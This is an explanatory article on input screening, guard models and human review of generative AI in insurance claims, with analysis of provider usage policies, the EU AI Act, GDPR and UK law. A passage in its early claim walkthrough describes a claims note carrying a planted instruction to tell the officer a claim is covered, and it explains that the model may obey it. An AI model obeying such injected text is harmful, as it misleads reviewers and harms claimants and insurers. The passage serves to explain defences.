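# Screening prompts and human review in high-risk uses of generative AI

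## How a prompt is screened and an answer reviewed

Prompt screening and human review are two checks that organisations use when they apply generative AI, software that produces text or other material on request, to sensitive work. An input screen is a program that compares each prompt with a set of rules before the model answers, looking for private data, discriminatory requests and other breaches of policy. A prompt is everything the model receives in a request, including the typed question, attached files and any documents the software fetches by itself. In decision review, a person checks the model's answer before anyone gives it as advice or uses it to make a decision about someone.

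Decision review matters most in high-risk uses, those that can materially affect a person's health, rights, money, work, housing, education or access to services. AI providers' rules and the law require a human reviewer for some of these uses. Reviewers also miss errors, so having one does not guarantee that the check works.

Insurance claims handling combines prompt screening with human review. In the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, nearly two-thirds of the 347 European insurers that responded already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. At the German insurer Allianz, a tool called Insurance Copilot gives claims staff recommendations, and the claims handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. The example that follows uses an invented insurer that works in much the same way.

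### One claim, from question to letter

A man cancels a holiday because he needs back surgery, and he claims the cost of the trip on his travel insurance. His policy excludes any condition that a doctor treated in the year before he bought it. A claims handler pastes a letter from the man's doctor into the insurer's AI assistant and asks whether to deny the claim.

The assistant's software adds the policy wording and the notes on the claim file to the prompt, and the input screen checks all of it. Simple pattern matching finds the claimant's name and patient number. A guard model, which is a language model that classifies prompts or answers against written rules, detects health details in the letter. The screen then sets a flag to mark that the prompt may break a rule. A flag may lead only to a log entry, or to a warning, a redaction, a block or human review. The *International AI Safety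 Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists similar responses for anyone who runs an AI system: logging, filtering or altering content, flagging unusual activity, and shutting the system down.

In this case the screen redacts the name and number and holds the rest, because the insurer's rules allow health details only when a claim depends on them. A privacy officer opens the held prompt, sees that it concerns a trip cancelled for surgery, and releases it.

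The screen runs after the software has added its documents because a screen that checked only the typed question would miss any instructions planted in them. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, follow a similar query through an Indian insurer's assistant and warn that a claims note can carry a planted instruction, such as one to tell the officer that the claim is covered. The model may obey the note because it receives instructions and data together, with nothing to distinguish them.

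The guard model also classifies the request as high-risk, because the handler is asking whether to refuse someone a payment. This label is separate from the health-data flag. A request can be high-risk without involving health data, such as a question about denying a claim for a broken fence. Correcting the spelling in a medical letter involves health data but isn't high-risk, because it doesn't affect any decision about a claim. At this insurer, the high-risk label's only practical effect is that an adjuster must sign off before any letter goes to the claimant.

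The model then recommends denying the claim because the claimant had back pain in January, before he bought the policy in March. The adjuster reads the recommendation alongside the letter and the policy wording. She notices that the doctor examined the claimant in January but did not treat him. The exclusion covers only treated conditions, so she overturns the recommendation, and the insurer pays.

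Someone should then find out why the assistant got it wrong. The software may have fetched last year's policy wording, which excluded any condition with earlier symptoms. In that case, the answer followed from the wrong document, and the document store needs fixing. If the right wording was in the prompt and the answer contradicted it, the model or its instructions need changing. Darapaneni and colleagues propose two scores to distinguish these cases. Context recall measures whether the fetched documents contained what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether the answer follows from them. Low context recall points to a retrieval failure, whatever the faithfulness score. Adequate recall with low faithfulness points to the model. If both are adequate, the fault may lie in the answer assumed to be correct in scoring, or in the scoring itself, and a person has to check.

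All of this requires a log. Darapaneni and colleagues specify that it should record, among other things, who asked and for what purpose, the screen's verdicts, which documents the software fetched, the versions of the model and its standing instructions, and whether the answer was allowed, sent for review or refused, with the reviewer's name and reasons. The insurer can then reconstruct the decision if the claimant later disputes it. Allianz is developing systems with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that log every decision, rationale and data source.

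A complete log also creates a new store of personal data, in this case about the condition of people's backs. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest keeping the structure of every request (which document, which version, which verdict) but keeping the full text only if the answer went to review, was refused or became a record. They count an answer as a record once someone stores it outside the session, sends it to a person or system that did not ask for it, or relies on it. The adjuster's case meets this test, so its full text is kept.

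### Flag review and decision review

The privacy officer did flag review, in which a person checks a flagged prompt to decide whether it broke a rule. The adjuster did decision review, checking whether the answer was right for this claimant under this policy.

A prompt can comply with every rule and still produce a wrong answer, as the one about the back surgery did, and a prompt that breaks the rules can produce a correct answer. Suppose the handler had pasted the claimant's entire medical history, including a psychiatric diagnosis and a note about his sister's illness, and the assistant had correctly recommended payment. The adjuster would have found nothing to correct, but the insurer would still have exposed two people's private information for no reason. An organisation that treats prompt screening or answer review as a substitute for the other leaves one of these kinds of failure unchecked.

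Flag review and decision review also need different people. A flag reviewer must know the data and conduct rules and have permission to open prompts that may contain things most staff should never see. A decision reviewer must know insurance and have the authority to pay a claim that the assistant would refuse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that effective oversight is often divided in this way, with an operator monitoring single outputs, a domain expert taking borderline cases, developers studying the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitoring what passes between operators and developers.

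Splitting the work can mean that neither reviewer takes responsibility, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified when they applied their planning template to a hiring system with two designated overseers. At the insurer, an adjuster who sees that a privacy officer has "cleared" a case may take the clearance as a judgement on the claim, when the officer never looked at the policy wording.

### In, on and over the loop

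The adjuster approves each denial before it goes out, an arrangement commonly called a human in the loop. A human on the loop watches a system that acts on its own and steps in when something looks wrong. A human over the loop sets the system's goals and limits and checks its overall results. Usage varies widely. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, uses "human in command" to mean roughly a human over the loop, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that writers apply "in the loop" even to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

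Baum and Laux propose a cleaner test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if no decision comes out without their contribution, and on the loop if they can stop or change a process that otherwise runs to its end. Suppose the insurer's system sends each denial letter at five o'clock unless an adjuster objects. Her screen might look the same as before, with the same recommendation and buttons, but the letters now go out even if she is ill that day, so she has moved from in the loop to on it. If the system required her signature before sending each letter, she would still be in the loop, however routine the signing was.

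The test also applies to flag review. The privacy officer was in the loop because the screen held the prompt until he released it. If the screen had let the prompt through and queued the flag for Friday, he could have disciplined the handler or tightened the rules, but the data would already have reached the model.

All three positions could exist at one insurer. An adjuster signs each denial. A supervisor watches the small claims that the system pays automatically and can halt a payment that looks odd. The head of claims decides which claims may be paid without a person's approval, then compares the monthly totals of denials, complaints and reversals with what she expected. Allianz already uses different arrangements. Its *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, in which seven AI agents handle tasks from coverage checks to fraud detection and a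 person makes the final payout decision. In the company's German pet insurance, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

Each position has a weakness. Approving every case gives the tightest control but is the slowest, and Darapaneni and colleagues warn that it becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. It is hardly feasible for some services, and Bengio and colleagues give the example of chat applications with millions of users. A person on the loop has to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. A person over the loop won't notice one wrongly denied traveller until there are enough such denials to change a total. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend layering the three by stakes, with individual approval kept for cases above a set value or for vulnerable people. That seems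 right for the insurer, though a sum that is small to the company may be large to the claimant.

### Measuring a screen or a reviewer

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling real problems from harmless cases using imperfect evidence. Any such check can miss a problem or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose claims staff send 100 prompts in a day, and 10 break a rule.

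| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all prompts that are breaches, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The detection rate is the share of breaches that the screen catches, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable prompts that it wrongly flags, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are breaches, 8 of 17, or about 47%.

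People easily confuse the last two. A false positive rate of 10% does not mean that 10% of the flags are false. More than half of them are, because acceptable prompts so outnumber breaches that a small share of the former exceeds a large share of the latter. Writing *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, the relation is:

precision = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

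If the staff become more careful and only 1% of prompts break a rule, the screen's precision falls to about 7%, even though the software hasn't changed. Out of 1,000 prompts, it catches 8 of the 10 breaches and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 acceptable prompts. The privacy officer, who used to open about two flags for each real breach, now opens about thirteen.

Precision is also much easier to measure than the detection rate, because the officer can calculate it from the flags they already have. To find the two missed breaches, someone has to check the prompts that the screen let pass. Another way to estimate the detection rate is to plant known breaches and count how many the screen catches.

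The same measures also apply to the adjuster, with wrong recommendations in place of breaches. If the assistant is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, an adjuster who approves everything unread will be right 95 times but have a detection rate of zero. Her false positive rate, the share of correct recommendations she rejects, will also be zero, which may look like good work to a manager who tracks only that rate.

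Darapaneni and colleagues state that if checks fail independently, the share of failures that gets past all of them is the product of the shares that each one misses. Two checks that each miss 20% would let through 4%. But the rule helps only where both checks can detect the failure in question. An input screen cannot detect that the model will misread an exclusion clause, so it misses 100% of such errors, and the share that gets through is the share that the adjuster misses.

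### Automation bias

Another reason to doubt the adjuster's independence is that she sees the assistant's recommendation before she makes up her mind. She may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers two errors.

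A commission error is following wrong advice. The adjuster reads that the claimant had back pain in January, sees the recommendation to deny, and signs, although the doctor's letter open in front of her shows that he received no treatment. She lacks a reason to give the letter more weight than the recommendation.

An omission error occurs when a reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the claimant had paid extra for cover of existing conditions, and the assistant's summary left this out. The adjuster has no bad argument to catch, so she has to search the file for the missing fact, and a tidy summary gives her good reason to think she doesn't need to. The Australian government's *Key terms* defines a human in the loop as someone who reviews inputs as well as outputs, and this case shows why reviewing the inputs matters.

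The risk depends partly on how the adjuster learns about the case. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who forms a judgement alongside the system from one whose judgement depends on the system's account of the facts. Two adjusters may have the same power to refuse to sign, but if one reads the file and the other reads the assistant's summary, only the first can find what the summary left out.

Omission errors can also arise at the input screen. A handler who has grown used to its warnings may come to treat the absence of one as permission to paste in the text. In the table above, the screen did not flag two of the ten breaches.

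## When AI providers require human review

Companies that supply AI models set their own rules on when a person must check the output, and insurers that use the models must follow them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, requires a qualified reviewer for recommendations in eleven areas, including insurance. OpenAI has a shorter rule, in force since 20 November. The two rules differ enough that an insurer could comply with one and breach the other.

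### Anthropic's eleven areas

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies its review rule to what it calls high-risk AI recommendations.

| Area | Recommendations that need review |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advice on a person's rights, liability or case; documents for them to sign or file |
| Medical | Diagnosis, triage and treatment, including for mental health |
| Finance | Personal advice on specific investments or on a person's own taxes; tax returns |
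| Credit | Granting, refusing, setting or cutting credit; credit scores for those decisions |
| Insurance | Underwriting or pricing a policy; deciding a claim or coverage; cancelling or not renewing |
| Housing | Accepting, rejecting or ranking applicants; ending a tenancy; eviction or foreclosure |
| Employment | Screening and hiring; promotion, pay, shifts, appraisal, discipline and dismissal |
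| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading decisive exams, except multiple choice; misconduct findings; professional licences |
| Healthcare access | Priority on waiting lists; eligibility for treatment or care, and ending it |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility, amount, suspension and termination |
| Legal status and adjudication | Outcomes of civil, administrative or arbitration cases; immigration, asylum and citizenship |

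The list omits decisions in policing and criminal justice because Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude to make or suggest them, even with human review.

The rule covers recommendations as well as decisions, so it applied to the back-surgery claim even though the adjuster made the final decision. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. An experienced claims adjuster meets this definition, but the privacy officer who released the prompt doesn't unless he also knows travel insurance.

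The review has to happen before a denial is sent, so the adjuster must be in the loop, in Baum and Laux's sense. The system that sends each denial at five o'clock unless she objects would breach the policy on any day she was ill, because denials would go out unreviewed. However, Anthropic does not define "meaningfully", and the policy sets no minimum review time, list of documents to open or detection rate to reach. Signing recommendations unread is clearly a breach, but it is harder to say whether reading the assistant's summary without the file is enough.

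The insurer must also tell the claimant clearly that AI was used to produce the recommendation, though it need not name Anthropic or Claude. This duty covers anyone subject to a decision based on such a recommendation, even a claimant who deals only with the adjuster.

Anthropic has a separate rule for machines that act on Claude's output without a person's approval and could injure someone, such as a delivery robot, a factory press or a drug pump. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". The machine must stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails. The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce any limits on factors such as speed, force and dose. Household devices are exempt if they run within the manufacturer's safety limits and could cause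 no more than discomfort or inconvenience.

### Work that needs no review

Anthropic does not require human review for work that relates to a high-risk recommendation without providing one, such as general information. The assistant may therefore explain to a customer what an insurance exclusion for treated conditions usually means. If it tells him whether the exclusion applies to his own back condition, it is making a coverage determination, and a qualified person must review the answer before he gets it.

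Carrying out a decision a person has already made is also exempt. Once the adjuster has decided to deny a claim, the assistant can draft the letter and update the file without a second review. It can also explain her decision to the claimant, as long as it adds no new recommendation. If the claimant asks whether he could sue and the assistant assesses his chances, it is giving legal advice.

Another exemption covers applying a fixed rule, formula or algorithm, provided this involves no judgement about the individual. If a policy pays €100 for each night in hospital, the assistant can calculate the payment. Applying the exclusion for treated conditions to the back-surgery claim requires judgement about whether the January appointment counted as treatment, even though the exclusion looks like a fixed rule.

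The exemption for internal drafting, research, summaries and analysis leaves the largest gap. If the insurer turned off the recommendations and had the assistant only summarise each file, Anthropic would require neither a review nor disclosure. But the adjuster could still deny a valid claim because of something the summary left out.

### The exception for favourable decisions

Where the law permits, Anthropic waives prior review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person concerned. The waiver covers paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions does not qualify.

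Suppose the man with the bad back claims €2,000 for his holiday. If the assistant recommends paying all of it, the insurer can send the money without anyone looking at the file. But the adjuster must first review a recommendation to pay €1,500 because he could have cancelled sooner, to deny the claim, or to pay only if he sends a second medical certificate.

It is unclear whether a claim needs human review when the policy has an excess, an amount the policyholder must bear himself. This case is common. With an excess of €100, the insurer pays €1,900 on a fully valid claim of €2,000. Subtracting the excess is applying a fixed rule, but €1,900 is also a reduced amount. If every reduced amount required review, every claim under a policy with an excess would need an adjuster, and the exception would be of little use to the insurer.

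The exception waives only the human review. The duty to tell the claimant that AI is being used appears to remain, and Anthropic warns that legal obligations such as disclosure may also apply.

The exceptions don't include approving a loan, accepting a tenant or hiring an applicant, so these decisions still need review. Anthropic doesn't explain why it treats them differently. One possible reason is that accepting one applicant for a job or a flat means rejecting the others, and that a loan can harm the borrower. A wrongly paid insurance claim mostly costs the insurer, which has its own reasons to check a sample of payments.

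### OpenAI's rule and the move from decisions to actions

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers any step that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services, or other "consequential interests". OpenAI lists twelve areas as examples, so a use outside them can still fall under the rule. Insurance is one of the twelve, and most of the others resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI also includes critical infrastructure and the safety components of products.

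A separate OpenAI clause prohibits building or offering an AI tool that gives other people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also prohibits implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials. OpenAI doesn't define appropriate involvement. A lawyer who checks every answer would surely count, but it is less clear whether a lawyer who approved the tool's instructions once, before launch, would.

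In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, the prohibition on automation covered only "high-stakes decisions". The current version covers "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps", which OpenAI describes as a clarification. The change matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks through other software. Suppose an adjuster asks an agent to investigate a suspicious claim, and the agent reports the claimant to a shared fraud register and suspends his policy. Under the old wording, the insurer might have argued that nobody had yet decided the claim. Under the new wording, each step needs human review if it materially affects the claimant.

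OpenAI had already applied part of this idea to ChatGPT agent. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to automate stock trades or other investment transactions. It also told them not to automate decisions about insurance, credit and other sensitive matters without human involvement.

Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. But its review rule applies only when there is a recommendation in one of the eleven areas. Suspending the claimant's policy would probably count as an insurance decision. Reporting him to the fraud register is harder to classify, though other parts of Anthropic's policy, such as those on privacy, might apply.

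### Where the two policies diverge

The law firm Baker Donelson observed in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that OpenAI's October 2025 policies mirrored Anthropic's approach to professional advice. The current policies would treat the insurer's claims differently.

Anthropic lets the insurer pay the €2,000 automatically. OpenAI has no exception for favourable decisions. A payment of that size plausibly affects the claimant's "consequential interests", so on a literal reading a person has to review it. An insurer that moved its assistant from Claude to an OpenAI model might therefore need reviewers for payments it used to make automatically.

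Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI about denials of insurance claims. OpenAI requires human review but does not specify who should do it, when, or with what power to change the result, so a junior clerk who glances at each denial might satisfy the wording. Anthropic requires review by a qualified person with authority over the outcome. It also requires the insurer to tell the claimant about the AI, which OpenAI's usage policies do not.

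Anthropic's usage policy covers anyone who submits a prompt, including people who use Claude inside another company's product. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that this includes customers who get Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. At the insurer, the policy therefore applies to the company, any supplier that built the assistant and the handler who types the question. Anthropic's terms of service also require users to warrant that neither their inputs nor the actions they direct Claude to take will break the policy. OpenAI's policies apply to all use of its services, while its clause on licensed advice is aimed at those who build or offer tools for others.

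Each company can also relax its rules. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners case by case.

A reseller can add its own duties. The data platform Databricks sells access to OpenAI's models, and its *OpenAI high risk use case mitigation requirements* classify risk by type of application. Customers must keep chat tools to a defined topic, authenticate or log outside users, and have a person review AI-written code before putting it into production. None of these steps involves checking a decision about an individual, so an insurer could complete them all and still breach OpenAI's own rule. If the insurer's assistant runs on a Google or Microsoft model, the insurer has to check that company's terms instead.

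### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required a qualified professional to review legal, medical and financial advice before a business gave it to consumers. It banned automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing, and had no specific rule for insurance.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced those bans with a requirement for human review and extended it to seven categories, including insurance claims. In *Updating our Usage Policy*, which announced the change, the company explained that some decisions significantly affect individuals and need specialised expertise.

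Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then limited the requirements to "consumer-facing" outputs and excluded dealings between businesses, effective 15 September 2025. This limit was hard to apply to an internal claims tool, whose output goes to an employee but affects a consumer. *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, an entry in ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes the clause from that period. A professional had to review advice and subjective decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers", so the adjuster still had to check denials. But the insurer had to disclose the AI only if it presented the model's outputs directly to the claimant, so a claimant who received a letter in the adjuster's own words might never have learned that AI was involved.

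Anthropic's current policy, published on 8 October 2026, replaces the consumer-facing test with a test of whether the recommendation concerns an individual. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, and Cornelißen reports that Anthropic considers the duties for high-risk uses unchanged. However, the new wording seems broader for disclosure, at least, because the insurer now has to tell the man about the AI no matter who writes the letter.

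Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the list also changed from seven broad categories to eleven named areas and no longer includes automatically generated content for publication.

Anthropic's current policy makes the qualified person who reviews an output responsible for its accuracy, whereas in 2024 the business that delivered it was responsible. An insurer, for example, still has to put the controls in place, but its adjuster is now responsible for any wrong recommendation she approves, even if she approved it because the assistant's summary misled her.

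### How a provider could learn of a breach

A provider receives the prompt and returns the answer. An insurance adjuster's review comes afterwards, usually in the insurer's own systems, so Anthropic may not be able to tell from a request for a claim recommendation whether she will study the file or sign without reading it.

Some breaches would leave traces that guard models could look for. For example, the assistant might have standing instructions to send denials without approval, or an agent might recommend a denial and call the letter-sending tool a second later. Otherwise the provider would probably learn of a breach only from an employee, a claimant, a journalist or a court case. Disclosure helps because a claimant who knows that AI was involved can ask who checked its output, but an insurer that skips the review may also skip the disclosure.

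OpenAI once required developers to submit their applications and wait for approval, according to the changelog in its usage policies. It ended the wait in October 2022 and the registration requirement that November, and turned to automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI could at least have used a pre-launch review to establish who was supposed to sign the denials.

In a statement published by Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) distinguished its policy restrictions from the safeguards built into its models, and described human review of high-stakes decisions as a matter of policy. This requirement therefore relies heavily on customers following it.

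According to Rijo, Anthropic's previous policy let it restrict access if it learned of a violation, but suspicion is now enough. Anthropic can warn a customer, or throttle, limit, suspend or end their access. The lower threshold makes sense because Anthropic can rarely confirm this kind of breach from outside, but it also puts compliant customers at more risk of a mistaken penalty. A log of who reviewed each denial, and why they approved it, would help the insurer respond if Anthropic suspected a violation. OpenAI can also withdraw access or impose other penalties, and it lets customers appeal.

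Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures on other kinds of misuse. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002% of them. Anthropic could count these breaches because they appeared in the requests themselves, as a missing review would not. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Neither figure measures compliance with the human-review rules, and neither company's usage policy commits it to publishing how often it enforces them. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing whether any customer has lost access for skipping a review.

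## When the law requires human review

The man whose claim the insurer nearly refused has no contract with the AI model's supplier, so he cannot enforce the supplier's usage policy, but legislation puts duties on the insurer itself. The laws differ mainly in when a person has to be involved. EU and UK data protection law gives companies a reason to have someone review a decision before it takes effect. From January 2027, a Colorado act will let people ask for a review after a refusal. The EU's AI Act requires a trained person who can override the system, but that person does not have to check every result.

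Several of these laws leave out travel insurance claims, and the back-surgery claimant gets most of his protection from data protection law.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk AI systems", a legal category narrower than the high-risk uses described so far. The Act divides the duties between the provider (here, the company that built the claims assistant) and the deployer (the insurer that uses it).

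*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a danger the Act emphasizes for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

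*Article 26*, from the same Commission edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must tell people if a system listed in the Act's Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

These two articles don't generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, an overseer on the loop could be enough. A system that sends letters at five o'clock unless someone objects might comply if the overseer had the means and the time to stop them. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement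 for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The automation bias clause offers limited protection, because an adjuster can know about automation bias and still sign a wrong denial. A supplier could argue that a page in the manual and an hour of training had made her aware of it. The word "effectively" seems to require more, but Article 14 sets no detection rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias, which makes compliance hard to test.

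### Which insurance systems the AI Act covers

Most systems that need this oversight appear in *Annex III* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The only insurance uses it includes are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. EIOPA describes the Act's scope for insurers the same way.

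The back-surgery claim falls outside the high-risk category for two reasons. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat accident and sickness cover as health insurance but exclude other non-life insurance, such as motor and home. Cover for a cancelled trip pays for a financial loss, so it probably doesn't count as health insurance. Even in health insurance, the draft excludes systems that check whether a claim is valid or calculate the payout.

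Suppose the man also had health insurance with the same company, and the assistant proposed excluding his back from next year's cover. That would be risk assessment, which the Commission's draft defines to include changes to exclusions, deductibles and limits. The Act would therefore apply to that proposal but not to a recommendation to refuse a bill for treating his back now, even though the refused bill could easily be worse for him.

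This reading could still change. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the guidelines will not be binding, but the firm expects regulators to use them as a benchmark.

A use on the list can also be exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk. *High-risk AI systems*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the qualifying cases: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already completed, looking for patterns in past decisions, and preparing for an assessment. The Commission's example of a narrow task is a tool that checks job applicants' professional registrations and reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

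A system can still be high-risk when a person signs the decision. For employment, the Commission's draft counts a system as making decisions even when a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output.

### The delay to December 2027

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law adopted that July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The EU legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification.

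The Act will apply to systems already in use on the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private health insurer that starts using a pricing system in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for years without meeting Article 14. This exemption may be less useful for generative AI, because suppliers often replace the underlying models, and it is debatable whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

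### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018 and does not list specific sectors. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing to pay under an insurance contract very likely qualifies, because it affects the claimant's contractual rights.

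A company may take such a decision without human involvement if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the result, and demand that someone at the company intervene. Article 22 therefore provides for review on request after an automated decision, but only if that decision was lawful.

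The rules are stricter for health data, which a fully automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The doctor's letter is health data, so the contract alone would not justify an automatic denial. National law can add exceptions. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, lets insurers automate a claims decision, even with health data, if the customer gets what he asked for. Anthropic makes a similar exception for favourable decisions.

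If the adjuster reads the file and makes up her own mind, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. The insurer then avoids the restrictions on automation and the duty to offer human intervention later. That gives companies a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. Europe's data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

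The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

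The Court ruled that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency that knew how the score worked would have no duties under Article 22, and the bank would have duties but not the information to fulfil them.

Suppose an outside company runs the claims assistant and sends the insurer a recommendation on each case, which the adjusters almost always follow. Under the Court's reasoning, the outside company may be making the decisions. If the insurer runs the assistant itself, the question is whether the adjuster is really involved in the decision. The ruling sets no percentage of agreement above which adjusters are relying too heavily on the assistant. The agreement rate would be a poor test because, when the assistant is usually right, a careful adjuster and one who never opens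 a file will both agree with it most of the time.

Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The European Parliament and the Council would have to agree to the proposal. Regulation 2026/1744 amended the AI Act and two product laws but not the GDPR, and in October 2026 *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described Article 22 as restricting automated decisions. Rijo also links Article 22 to an €825 million fine against Uber.

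### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". In general, a British company may now automate a significant decision if it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

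Health data remains an exception. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that a company may base an automated decision even partly on such data only if it has either the person's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a recognised condition of substantial public interest. UK law has one of these conditions for insurance, so a British travel insurer may be able to deny the back-surgery claim automatically, though it would have to show that it met every part of the test.

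The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". According to the ICO's draft, a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

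The reviewer should do this for every decision, before the company applies it to anyone. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If the insurer's adjusters read one denial in ten, the other nine are still solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement either. The regulator also expects the company to record how the reviewer was involved.

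In one of the draft's examples, a clocking-in system reports that an employee has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The draft counts this as meaningful involvement, even though all the evidence came from the machine. This is a simple case because the manager can understand a list of arrival times at a glance. The adjuster has to compare a recommendation with a medical letter and a policy clause, and the draft doesn't specify how much of the file she must read.

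Some automated steps are not decisions because they only apply a rule a person has set, as when software rejects payment cards that a business has chosen not to accept. Like Anthropic's exemption for fixed rules, this reasoning would not cover the back-surgery denial, which requires evaluating the claimant's own information. The ICO also lists denial of insurance among the effects that may make a decision significant.

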